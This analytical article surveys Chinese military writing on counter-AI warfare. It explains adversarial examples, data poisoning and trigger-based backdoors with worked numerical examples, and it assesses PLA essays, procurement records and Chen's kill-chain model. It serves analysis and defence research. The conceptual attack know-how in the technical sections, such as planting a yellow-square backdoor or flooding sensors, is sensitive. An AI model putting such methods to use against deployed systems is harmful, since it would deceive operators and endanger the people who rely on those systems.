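# Counter-AI warfare in Chinese military writing: adversarial attacks as weapons against enemy AI

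## How machine-learning models are attacked, and who in China writes about it as warfare

Counter-AI warfare means military operations that deceive, degrade or disable the artificial intelligence an opponent relies on to find targets, sort intelligence and guide weapons. Since about 2019, officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and engineers in the country's defence industry have published arguments for such operations. Many of the techniques they have in mind come from adversarial machine learning, a civilian field in which researchers study how trained models can be made to fail, mostly to make them safer. Counter-AI warfare also includes older methods such as jamming, decoys and missile strikes on computers.

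### Intelligentization

The Chinese argument starts from the PLA's view of how war is changing, which divides military modernization into overlapping phases: mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化), based on networks, sensors and precision weapons, and intelligentization (智能化), based on AI. In his speech to the October 2017 Party congress, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and RAND (2026) counts it among his top priorities. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war and that the definitions are deliberately vague. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, read 52 Chinese articles on intelligentized war and found that most never define it. Two Chinese scholars cited by Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent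 Warfare?*, expect the current "germinating" phase of intelligentization to peak around 2030 and a developed phase to emerge around 2050.

These writers explain what they expect AI to do more clearly than they define it. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, summarizes the expectation as officers and AI making command decisions together. In the PLA's newspaper, 张 and 孟 (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, describe algorithms that process electromagnetic and network data in seconds or milliseconds, judge how reliable each item is, discard the clutter and give the commander ranked results. In a force that worked this way, anyone who could corrupt the algorithms would control much of what the commander sees. The PLA itself may not work this way. In a commentary from the same week, 张 (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, complained that some units have the new equipment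 but still plan and command by old habits.

### From an image to a label

A recognition model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, x, is a list of numbers. In a greyscale photograph, each number is the brightness of one pixel. In a radar return, each is the strength of the echo at one distance, or at one spot on the ground if the radar produces an image. The formula turns this list into a score for each possible label (tank, truck, empty field), and the software reports the highest-scoring label, f(x).

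Engineers train the model on many correctly labeled examples, while an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights so that the right label scores higher next time. Without a programmed definition of a tank, the model comes to rely on whatever patterns happened to separate tanks from trucks in those examples, including some that no person would notice.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an x that the model labels correctly and looks for a change δ, a list as long as x, whose size stays within a limit ε:

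- untargeted attack: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x);
- targeted attack: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model labels a tank as anything else. A targeted attack is usually harder because the model must give a specific wrong label, such as "civilian truck". Researchers often measure δ by the largest change to any single input value, so ε = 0.01 means that no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. They use this limit as a proxy for whether a person looking at the picture would notice the change.

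The simplest kind of model, a linear classifier, shows why such tiny changes work. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the picture as a tank if the total is above zero. Suppose it takes 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture of a tank scores +5. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. On a screen with 256 shades of grey, that shifts each pixel by two or three shades. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10, from +5 to −5, so the model no longer classifies the picture as a tank.

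Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. If each pixel randomly moves up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1 (0.001 times the square root of 10,000). The effect of a deliberate change grows with the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. A model that works well with a grainy camera can therefore still be fooled by a deliberate change no larger than the grain.

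Modern neural networks are not linear, but they behave roughly as if they were when their inputs change only slightly. The attacker can therefore replace the weights with the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes as each input changes. The attacker usually computes the gradient, changes the inputs slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats from the new position, keeping the total change within the limit ε.

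### Ways in

Specialists call these attacks evasion, and all of them happen after training, when the model is in use. Data poisoning happens earlier: the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns, and the fault remains in the finished model. A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. To create one, an attacker might add to the training set some pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the hull, all labelled "truck". The model learns to associate the square with trucks. It passes every ordinary test, but in combat it labels a tank with a yellow square as a truck. Poisoning requires access to the data of an opponent or its supplier, perhaps years ahead, while evasion only requires putting something in front of the sensor.

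Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about the target model. The linear example was a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including every weight. A black-box attacker can't see inside the model and must either send it many trial inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the target. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made against one model that also fool another. In war, transferability is probably the most important factor, since an attacker usually can't send trial inputs to an enemy's missile seeker without capturing one.

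Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. A digital attack, like the example above, alters the file after the sensor has recorded it, and the attacker controls every number in it. A physical attack alters the object or its surroundings with paint, a printed pattern, a heat source or a radar reflector. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern placed on or near an object to make a model misread it. The limit ε does not apply to a patch, which can be as garish as its designer likes but covers only a small area. The attacker does not control the distance, angle or weather when the sensor records the patch, and how much of the effect survives is disputed.

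Researchers report their results as an attack success rate, which means little unless they define it, because the same experiment can produce different rates. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack makes it fail on 600 of those 800. The success rate is 75% if it counts only the pictures the model originally got right, or 80% if it counts wrong answers across all 1,000, including the 200 the model got wrong before the attack. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong label and got it on 150 of the 800 pictures, the targeted success rate is about 19%. Adversarial robustness, the model's accuracy under attack, is 20%.

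Chinese military researchers have adopted this vocabulary. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), PLA researchers in 2024 listed data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as forms of soft kill, which disables a system by interference or deception instead of destroying it physically (a hard kill). "Reversal" is probably model inversion, in which an attacker infers a model's training data from its answers.

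### Who is writing

Most outsiders meet the argument in the PLA Daily (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper, which supplied 69% of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected for 2017 to 2020. Its military forum page (军事论坛) prints signed opinion essays, often without the author's affiliation, and one of its headings is 观点争鸣, "contending views". On 1 April 2021, for example, 许 and 史 (2021) warned commanders in *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* against taking an enemy's false data for true, and on the same page Liu Wentang praised scientific doubt, citing Descartes and the rice breeder Yuan Longping. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that technical questions get little attention in such outlets and that the opinions may not match what the technology can do.

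Some of the writers work at more authoritative institutions. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's highest-level institute for military research, and its people wrote over a quarter of those 52 articles, including a weekly PLA Daily series on military data in the autumn of 2019. The National Defense University educates senior officers and produces an edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that foreign analysts read closely. The National University of Defense Technology is more of an engineering school. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) selected four papers from a Chinese conference on command and control for *PLA Watch #5*, part of a monthly digest of PLA writing. Researchers from that university wrote or co-wrote three of them, all on lessons from Ukraine.

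The defence industry has its own institutes and journals, but they are closely tied to the PLA. In *美国数据智能领域国防预研布局分析* (2020), 刘, 秦 and colleagues examined ten American defence research projects on data and AI. They came from an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, from Tsinghua University and from the National Defense University. The science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, funded their work. Listed affiliations don't always show the military connection. 孙, who wrote *强军利器的人工智能技术* (2026), is an Academy of Military Science researcher with the rank of major general, but signs as a member of an advisory committee of the Chinese Association of Automation.

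Bresnick's review of 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to Chinese military AI gives the best picture of who the writers are. People in the PLA and its academies wrote 20, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12; eight gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. Bresnick thinks the writers are unlikely to misdescribe the technology on purpose, because they write for other Chinese specialists. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust journal articles more than newspaper essays on the same theme.

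### What a signed article is worth

A signed article shows that its author holds a view, or is at least willing to sign it, and that an editor thought it fit to print, but not that the PLA has adopted the view. Puranen and Kukkola describe the PLA's procedure for adopting ideas about war. The PLA settles with the Party leadership on the prevailing "form of warfare" (战争形态), which becomes one of the foundations of the military strategic guidelines. In the current guidelines the form of warfare is still informatized, and China has published no strategy document on military AI. If intelligentized warfare as a whole has not been through the procedure, the ideas in an essay on one branch of it have not either.

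A smaller sign of adoption, though a stronger one than a dozen forum essays, would be a definition of counter-AI operations in the 军语, the PLA's own glossary of military terms. Its editors seem to have just revised it, judging by a headline shown beside *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* on 中国军网, the PLA's news site.

English-language coverage sometimes fails to distinguish attacks on AI models from deception that also works on people. Defense One states that the PLA "is teaching troops to fight the model as much as the soldier". One of its examples is an August 2023 drill in which an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets and made pilots tell them apart, which pilots had to do long before anyone worried about AI. The better example is an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, where one side used decoy guns and imitation unit signatures to draw fire from an opponent with AI-assisted targeting.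 That opponent lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise is real evidence that the PLA trains to deceive forces that use AI, but much weaker evidence that it trains for anything like poisoning or crafted inputs, because a good decoy gun also fools people.

Censorship and secrecy distort the published record in ways that are hard to correct for. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick reads recommendations ("China should develop better sensors") as veiled admissions of weakness. Authors may censor themselves, and the state can remove whole publications. Authors outside the PLA mostly lack access to sensitive programmes, and those inside may not know about the latest work or may not be allowed to discuss it. The rules have also tightened, and Morris and colleagues list a revised counter-espionage law in 2023, measures on spreading military information online in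 February 2025 and a regulation on protecting defence-industry sites in May 2025.

One likely effect is that the literature contains many concepts and American examples but few results from Chinese weapons. The open record is therefore fairly good evidence of which ideas circulate, but it doesn't reliably show what any unit can do, and a capability missing from it may or may not exist.

### The Chinese words

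English writers use several phrases for what may be a single Chinese term, and readers might take them for separate doctrines. On 20 May 2025, Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie published 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 in the PLA Daily. In the title, 反人工智能 means "anti-AI" and 作战 means "operations". Morris and colleagues translate the full phrase as "counter-AI operations" in their notes and "anti-AI warfare" in their main text. Defense One describes "counter-AI warfare", also from a PLA Daily article that May, which is very probably the same thing.

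反智能化 literally means "counter-intelligentized" or "anti-intelligentization". It is broader, since 智能化 covers a whole way of fighting and not only the software. Writers in Taiwan use 反智慧化, because they say 智慧化 where mainland writers say 智能化. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張 urges the navy to develop 反智慧化 techniques, including data pollution and tactical decoys, against the PLA's AI.

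Other terms overlap with the subject without matching it.

| Chinese | Word for word | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 反人工智能作战 | operations against AI | counter-AI warfare, in the PLA Daily's own headline |
| 反智能化 | against intelligentization | the same aim, applied to a whole AI-based way of fighting |
| 反无人 | against the unmanned | mostly finding, jamming and shooting down drones |
| 算法对抗 | confrontation of algorithms | one side's software against the other's; sometimes attacks on models |
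| 数据欺骗 | data deception | false information for people or machines |
| 制智权 | command of intelligence | superiority in AI and decision-making, by analogy with command of the air |
| 智攻, 智防 | intelligent attack, intelligent defence | attack and defence in intelligentized war generally |
| 对抗样本 | adversarial sample | adversarial example, in the technical sense |
| 数据投毒 | data poisoning | corruption of training data, in the technical sense |

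反无人 is the easiest of these terms to overcount. 裴 and 石 (2026), both of the National Defense University, write about 反无人智能技术, roughly "technology against intelligent unmanned systems". Their examples are lasers, microwave weapons and an American interceptor that uses AI to lock on to drones, none of which attacks a model. *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* (童 and 黄, 2024) contrasts 智攻 with 智防, and these terms are broader still.

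Newspaper writing also uses terms more loosely than technical writing does. 许 and 史 warn that "bad data" (坏数据) that an enemy deliberately releases can infect intelligent weapons and make them behave stupidly. The methods they list are troop movements, disguised targets and imaginary deployments, which would mislead a model while it is in use, although their warning sounds like a description of data poisoning. Their example of data deception is the Allied bombing before the Normandy landings, when two tons of bombs fell on Calais for every ton on Normandy. Their "bad data" also includes records that are merely out of date or badly typed.

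Finally, the word 对抗 is ambiguous. In computer science papers it translates "adversarial", as in 对抗样本 (adversarial example). In military Chinese it has long meant confrontation or countermeasures, and 电子对抗 (electronic countermeasures) is part of the Chinese name of a college at the National University of Defense Technology. So 算法对抗 in an officer's essay may refer to crafted inputs that make a classifier fail, or only to two armies competing to have faster software, and often the surrounding sentence doesn't make clear which.

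## The case for treating enemy AI as a target

The argument for attacking enemy AI grew out of articles on how the PLA should use AI itself. The first writers wanted the PLA to have better algorithms than the enemy and assumed that this would impair the enemy's judgment. PLA authors only later listed the parts of an AI system as targets.

### Out-thinking the enemy

Two PLA researchers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, described future war as "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗). In Eastwood's summary (*A Smarter Battlefield?*, 2019), each side tries to understand the battlefield better than the other while disrupting the other's understanding, and this replaces the older aim of controlling land, sea and air. The summary doesn't distinguish a commander's understanding from a computer's output.

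In January 2019 Li Minghai, an analyst writing in the PLA Daily, extended the idea to what he called the "algorithm game" (算法博弈). In Li's account, the side with better algorithms can predict how the battle will develop and find the best way to fight it, and so wins before the fighting starts. Fast computers, preferably quantum ones, would generate new options after each enemy move so that this side could keep disrupting the enemy's plans.

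Li was describing a contest of speed, in which the enemy's plans fail because the situation keeps changing. It doesn't involve tampering with the enemy's software. The changes would also hurt a predictive model, which learns from past situations and does badly on unfamiliar ones. Eastwood points out that Li gave no concrete steps for building the "cloud brain" that was supposed to make these decisions, and expected it to take decades.

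A year later, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020) used the PLA Daily's forum page to call for "command of intelligence" (制智权), superiority in AI and decision-making. They wrote that informatized war has people in the loop while intelligentized war has data in the loop, so the two sides compete first for control of data. Nearly all of their essay is about what the PLA should build:

- data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors;
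- computing power to link and interpret it;
- algorithms to plan operations;
- weapons that can use the results.

Li and Zhao mention the enemy in one line. They borrow the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect that if the PLA runs its own cycle efficiently, the enemy will get stuck repeating the first two steps endlessly. Suppose an enemy headquarters needs ten minutes to collect reports and make sense of them, and the PLA rearranges its forces every eight. The headquarters would have to start again before it had decided anything, so speed alone would disrupt it, as in the algorithm game.

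The list matters more than the line about the loop, because in 2025 the PLA Daily listed as targets the same three things that were to be built in 2020: data, computing power and algorithms.

That May, a writer in 解放军报 (2020), the PLA Daily, discussed the dangers of military AI. The writer argued that because war is competitive, breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to data poisoning. The writer meant this as a warning, but it is just as useful to an attacker.

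### Bad data and a library of weak points

Two essays on the 1 April 2021 forum page come closer to an offensive programme, although only one is about intelligent machines.

Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (许正忠, 史文丽) warned about "bad data" but also favored using it against the enemy. They expected data deception to spread from people to machines, because unmanned weapons would learn from data, then choose targets and strike on their own. They also expected it to continue in peacetime. They argued that commanders should therefore adopt a "data war" (数据战) outlook, screening out the enemy's bad data and becoming good at producing their own to hide intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions.

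One of Xu and Shi's historical examples fits machine learning better than they seem to have noticed. In the ancient campaign that ended at Maling, the strategist Sun Bin had the invading army of Qi build 100,000 cooking stoves on the first day, 50,000 on the second and 30,000 on the third. The opposing general, Pang Juan, concluded that more than half of the invaders had deserted, gave chase and died in an ambush. Xu and Shi use the story to warn against drawing large conclusions from small data, and think Pang Juan should also have looked at soldiers, horses, supplies and footprints. But the story also shows that an attacker who understands how the other side draws its inferences can do a lot of harm with true observations. The stoves were real, so software that screens for corrupted records would have passed all three counts, and a forecasting model would have extrapolated the decline much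 as Pang Juan did.

On the same page, Zhao Xiangang (赵先刚) urged officers to "collect weaknesses" (集弱) by studying an opponent's systems methodically and storing what they find in a "vulnerability library" (漏洞库). He started from the premise that no weapon, force or theory is perfect. Some weak points are built in, and analysts can find them by taking a system apart on paper. Others appear only in combat, when terrain or the enemy's actions turn a strength into a weakness.

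Zhao's example of the built-in kind was the American idea of network-centric warfare, in which sensors, headquarters and weapons share one picture of the battlefield. Its supporters hold that a network's power grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhao countered with a claim from network management that complexity grows with the cube. Doubling the nodes would then multiply power by four and complexity by eight, so a growing network would offer more places where a small attack has a large effect. Both rules are closer to slogans than to measurements. Zhao credited Russia with developing this idea into a theory of attacking networks by destroying nodes, suppressing signals and jamming navigation, all with modest technology and at low cost.

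Zhao used the civil war battle of Menglianggu to illustrate weaknesses that appear in combat. The Nationalists had 17 divisions in the area, against nine Communist infantry columns and one special column. But heavy equipment slowed the Nationalists' best division, the 74th, in the mountains, and the Communists concentrated enough troops to outnumber it five to one. A recognition model can have the same weakness if its engineers train it on pictures from one kind of terrain and its owners use it in another.

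Zhao didn't make that comparison, and the essay isn't about AI. Zhao warned that if the PLA looks only at an opponent's strengths, it will keep copying them, which does nothing for its ability to fight asymmetrically. Counter-AI writers later applied this general argument to software.

### The soft-kill list of 2024

Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer report the 2024 list of soft-kill techniques (data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks) in Defense One, but they do not give the study's title or name its authors. It could conceivably be the paper on attack and defence in intelligentized war that Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (童寿维, 黄树海) published that year in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, but it is a poor match. Tong and Huang work at an engineering institute in Chongqing, and their abstract discusses the relation between attack and defence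 in general and mentions none of the four techniques.

The list resembles the standard classification in civilian research and fits oddly under its military heading. If "reversal" means model inversion, it disables nothing by itself, though it might help an attacker build a substitute model for testing other attacks. The list, as Graham and Singer report it, does not specify how much access each technique needs or how long before a war it must begin, which a commander would want to know first.

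### Data, algorithms and computing power

Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's article, published in the PLA Daily in May 2025 as part of a series on intelligentized warfare, is very probably the most complete version of the offensive case. Graham and Singer summarize the scheme as attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, with all three at once being the most reliable way to "break intelligence."

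Attacks on data are meant to mislead an enemy AI that is otherwise working correctly by giving it false information. They include feeding it junk, adding corrupted examples to its data and distorting what its sensors record. The PLA would also disguise its own equipment, using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle match another's appearance, radar and heat signatures, and even engine vibration. The PLA writers classify attacks by the part of the system they exploit, whereas computer scientists usually classify them by when they happen. In computer science, only the corrupted examples would count as data poisoning, and a disguised vehicle would count as evasion.

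Attacks on algorithms exploit the way a model reaches its answers. They include crafted inputs, known as adversarial examples, and what Graham and Singer call logic tricks. The scheme also includes breaking the enemy software's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches.

The term reward comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a number for how well each attempt went and adjusts itself to score higher. For example, if engineers rewarded a search drone for every new radar contact, an enemy who scatters cheap reflectors over an empty valley may keep it there for hours. Most such software stops receiving rewards once training ends, so the enemy is exploiting behavior the drone has already learned. An attacker could corrupt the reward itself only if the software kept learning in the field.

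Graham and Singer cite other PLA analysts who say planners should test how enemy algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways that don't fit the patterns the software learned. Testing the algorithms is the hardest of the three without a captured system.

In the scheme Graham and Singer report, computing power is the only one of the three targets subject to hard kill. The PLA would strike data centres and the links to them with weapons or cyberattacks. The soft-kill method is to flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise until the enemy's computers can't keep up. Suppose a ship's computer can classify 500 radar contacts a second and normally receives 300. If an enemy adds 700 false contacts a second, the computer leaves half of the 1,000 unclassified, or its operators apply a cruder filter and risk discarding real ones. Because this method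 requires no knowledge of the model, it is the least demanding part of the scheme and the closest to ordinary jamming.

The case for attacking all three at once is that an AI system needs all of them to give a useful answer. If each attack had a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Combining them also makes recovery harder. A staff that discovers corrupted data can retrain its model only if it still has the computers. If it loses its data centre, it can fall back on smaller models aboard its vehicles, but disguised targets may fool those too.

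The sum overstates the attacker's chances, though, because they are not independent. A defender who compares several sensors before trusting any is protected against both bad data and crafted inputs. The attacks can also interfere with each other. A crafted radar signal works only if the enemy's receiver picks it up accurately, and broad electromagnetic noise would drown it out. Destroying a data centre also destroys any backdoor the attacker spent years placing in the models there. To get the full benefit, a force would have to decide which attack goes first and in which part of the spectrum, and Graham and Singer report nothing that detailed.

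The article got attention abroad immediately. The China specialist Lyle Goldstein told the South China Morning Post that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics" over the previous five years, in comments reproduced in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025). He found the combination of hard and soft means particularly interesting. Counter-drone writers in the PLA Daily had combined the two for some time. In July 2021, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong wrote in 解放军报 (2021) that operations against unmanned systems should join soft kill to hard destruction, and listed ways to break up swarms, wreck their networks and cut their links. Applying both means to the software's own components was new in 2025.

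### Writing in 2026

Articles from 2026 add more emphasis than detail about methods. In a January article on unmanned warfare, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defense University predicted that "algorithm confrontation" (算法对抗) would become more prominent, but they didn't say what it would consist of. They listed it alongside other trends, including a faster tempo of battle and the parallel rise of cheap and expensive drones.

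According to Chinascope's summary of a 1 January *People's Daily* article on electronic warfare, older systems identify enemy radars by checking a stored list and can take hours to identify an unfamiliar signal. A system that learns can do it in seconds. AI can also generate false targets realistic enough to mislead the enemy's radar, communications and guidance at the same time, causing the enemy to waste ammunition on them. Recommended defences against such AI include rapid frequency changes and AI-generated decoys.

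A system that learns new signals during the battle is in principle easier to poison than one whose training ended years ago, because the enemy chooses the signals it receives. The summary doesn't mention this possibility, which may be the most promising opening for an attacker in electronic warfare. *浅析电磁空间博弈智能化演进*, published in July 2026 on 中国军网, the PLA's news site, predicts that the increasingly intelligentized contest over the electromagnetic spectrum could decide the outcome of joint operations.

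Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are an obvious next target because military staffs have begun using them to summarize reports and draft plans. PLA writers seem to have published little or nothing on attacking an enemy staff's language models. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes a PLA Daily article about models that flatter their users, but that article was concerned with the PLA's own operations.

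The gap may not last, because the existing ideas carry over easily. A model that summarizes thousands of news items and intercepted messages for a headquarters will take in whatever an enemy plants among them. Researchers outside China have begun to treat this as a military problem. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) connects the rise of AI analysis of large datasets with data corruption as a military strategy. *AI Warfare* (Wang, Makanju and Shao) describes a strategic competition over algorithms, training datasets, AI rented as a service, and AI-generated content.

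### Three premises

Assembled from these separate essays, the offensive argument runs as follows.

1. The United States will depend on AI to find targets, interpret intelligence and control unmanned weapons.
2. Models that learn from data have faults that their makers can't all remove.
3. Exploiting those faults costs less than matching American AI.

It follows that China should prepare to attack American AI, and should start before a war, since some of the methods take years.

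The first premise has the most support. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) lists the American Maven Smart System among the AI tools that armed forces already use to support decisions. Goldstein thinks the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan, a proposal to fill the waters around Taiwan with unmanned craft, were wake-up calls for the PLA. The May 2020 writer in 解放军报 argued more generally that great powers face a prisoner's dilemma, because AI promises a strategic advantage and none of them will dare to fall behind, even while the technology is unreliable.

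The premise also fits what the Pentagon considers the PLA's principal theory of war. Under "system destruction", the PLA aims to paralyse an opponent by striking critical nodes such as communications networks, sensors and command systems, without having to destroy the opposing force piece by piece. Software that merges reports from many sensors into one picture is such a node. But if an American unit that loses this software can carry on by older methods, the attack only delays it. The attack's value therefore depends on how well American units can fight without their software, which the United States can train them to do.

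Adversarial examples give the PLA writers good reason to be confident in the second premise, since fixing the failures that engineers have found doesn't prove that none remain. American defence agencies take the problem seriously enough to fund research on it, and Graham and Singer cite the programmes GARD, on adversarial robustness, and TrojAI, on finding backdoors. But the argument also depends on the PLA being able to find faults and then trigger them from a distance, in equipment it has never examined. Zhao's library of vulnerabilities is a sensible answer to the difficulty of finding them, but a model's faults can change every time its owner retrains it, so the library's entries would go out of date.

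The third premise is the weakest. Zhao's claim that a small attack on a complex system can have a large effect is plausible, and deception has sometimes worked cheaply. Yang and Gao cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011, reportedly by electronic deception. But they also argue that fighting unmanned systems costs far more than using them. They put a Predator drone at about $3 million and an F-22 fighter at about $123 million. A defender who can't tell where cheap drones are coming from, or why, has to mobilize warning radars, interceptors and jammers against all of them.

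The two claims can both be true, because Yang and Gao were counting physical defences and Zhao was thinking of exploiting a flaw. If a flaw is available, exploiting it may well be the cheapest defence. The cost that matters is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Camouflage that costs $60,000 and defeats a model one time in fifty costs $3 million per success, as much as the Predator. The PLA would also have to add the cost of finding out which model it faces. None of the essays estimates either number.

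Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that such attacks are worth having, not that they can replace an AI force of one's own. Li and Zhao wanted China to build the same advantages that later writers proposed to attack in others. The argument also works for anyone facing an AI-dependent army, including China's. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception and other measures against China's increasingly capable sensors.

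### From print to training and purchases

Graham and Singer believe the PLA is already putting these ideas into practice. Most of their evidence shows the PLA practising deception in general, and some of it is older than the ideas. The air force drill with real and fake targets took place in August 2023, 21 months before the PLA Daily published its scheme. A 2024 study on unmanned underwater vehicles concerns defence, because it is about helping Chinese craft ignore acoustic decoys. The decoys at Zhurihe, which fooled an opponent with AI-assisted targeting, remain the best example from training.

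Graham and Singer also list Chinese companies whose products would be useful for the attack on data. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures together, JX Gauss sells full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics sells equipment that generates false target signals. These products would also be useful to an army that wasn't targeting AI, and the listings don't show who buys them.

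Purchasing documents should be better evidence, because the PLA has to say in them what it wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to identify the requests, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, where counter-AI projects ought to appear. They describe no request for a system to fool or poison an enemy's models.

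The nearest items they do describe have other purposes:

| What the PLA asked for | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| A system for making deepfakes, with a library of samples and sources in at least ten languages | Aimed mainly at people, though false video could also mislead software |
| A library of algorithms for interfering with communications | Attacks signals, not models |
| AI tools to find "backdoors" | Means hidden ways into computer networks, not faults in trained models |
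| A platform for "network deception" | Lures human intruders and traces them |
| Software to see through the camouflage of hidden personnel | Defeats deception instead of practising it |

This absence is some evidence that PLA units weren't buying adversarial attacks from commercial firms in quantity, since Probasco and colleagues would probably have noticed such purchases. Secrecy can't be assumed to explain every gap, because the PLA was open about other sensitive subjects, including tracking satellites and interfering with their signals.

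This is weak evidence, however. The collection contains no classified documents, and the PLA would have good reason to classify a method that stops working once the enemy learns of it. Most of the requests are small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA uses them largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Its own institutes could develop attacks on models without advertising. Probasco and colleagues also report the main themes rather than every document, and they leave most requests on robotics, autonomous vehicles and training for later studies. They can't tell which proposals led to working systems, so even a request for a model-poisoning tool would have shown only that the PLA intended to acquire one.

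The evidence is also limited because the requests all predate the scheme for attacking data, algorithms and computing power that the PLA Daily printed in May 2025. The last of them is from December 2024, so any purchases that followed from the scheme would be in the tenders of 2025 and 2026.

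## How defence-linked researchers turn attack papers into weapon concepts

The PLA Daily essayists named targets for counter-AI warfare but never estimated what hitting them would achieve. Engineers in the defence industry and at military universities have tried to find out, mostly by applying attack methods from civilian machine learning to tanks, airfields and radar images. They differ widely in how openly they say that the model to be fooled is an enemy's.

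Chen is the most open of these researchers, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, which appeared in English in 2022. Chen's employer is the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, which Long, Corbett and Shats (2024) list among the research and testing bodies of AVIC, a state-owned group, in *Organization and Structure of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)*. AVIC makes essentially all of China's domestic military aircraft, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Organization of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)*.

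Chen builds on earlier research, some of it Western. A 2018 study of adversarial examples in coalition operations, for example, had support from the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. Chen complains that most such work goes no further than detection, and so examines how adversarial examples would affect a whole military operation.

### Adding up the kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Chen takes the six steps of American targeting doctrine and adds up the time that each one needs:

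T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

Armed forces want AI partly because it shortens several of these times, and Chen assumes that the faster side is more likely to win. The proposal is to lengthen the enemy's times again by putting an adversarial pattern on whatever the enemy is looking at. The enemy's sensors then record the pattern and pass it to their software, so the defender doesn't have to break into a network.

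| Step | What Chen expects AI to do | What the attack is supposed to cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Assign sensors, nominate possible targets | Too few sensors go to the right area | Longer |
| Fix | Classify and identify the target | No accurate plan is possible | Longer, perhaps without limit |
| Track | Very little | Altered data reaches the later steps | Unchanged |
| Target | Rank targets, choose when to strike, estimate collateral damage | The strike order is useless | Longer |
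| Engage | Help control and evaluate the attack | The attack can't proceed normally | Unchanged |
| Assess | Judge whether the strike worked | Commanders misjudge what to do next | Longer |

Four of the six steps take longer, so the total time increases. The steps happen in sequence, so a failure in one delays all the later ones. In Chen's extreme case, the software never identifies the target, so the time for the fix step, T(fix), "goes to infinity" and the strike never happens.

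The time becomes infinite only if the enemy keeps relying on the same software. Suppose the software identifies a target in five seconds, a human analyst needs 20 minutes, and the staff takes two minutes to notice that the software is failing. If the staff has kept its analysts, identification under attack takes 22 minutes, which is far longer than five seconds but only two minutes longer than before it had AI.

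Chen's strongest claim is that, in the target step, the attacker can disrupt any AI module at will. This is hard to believe, because a painted pattern affects software that reads images, while a program that ranks targets may receive only a list of labels and positions. A wrong label in that list could still spoil the ranking, but the attacker couldn't choose which module to disrupt, or how. Chen also lists a module that estimates collateral damage, but doesn't discuss how a defender who corrupted that estimate could endanger civilians near its own bases.

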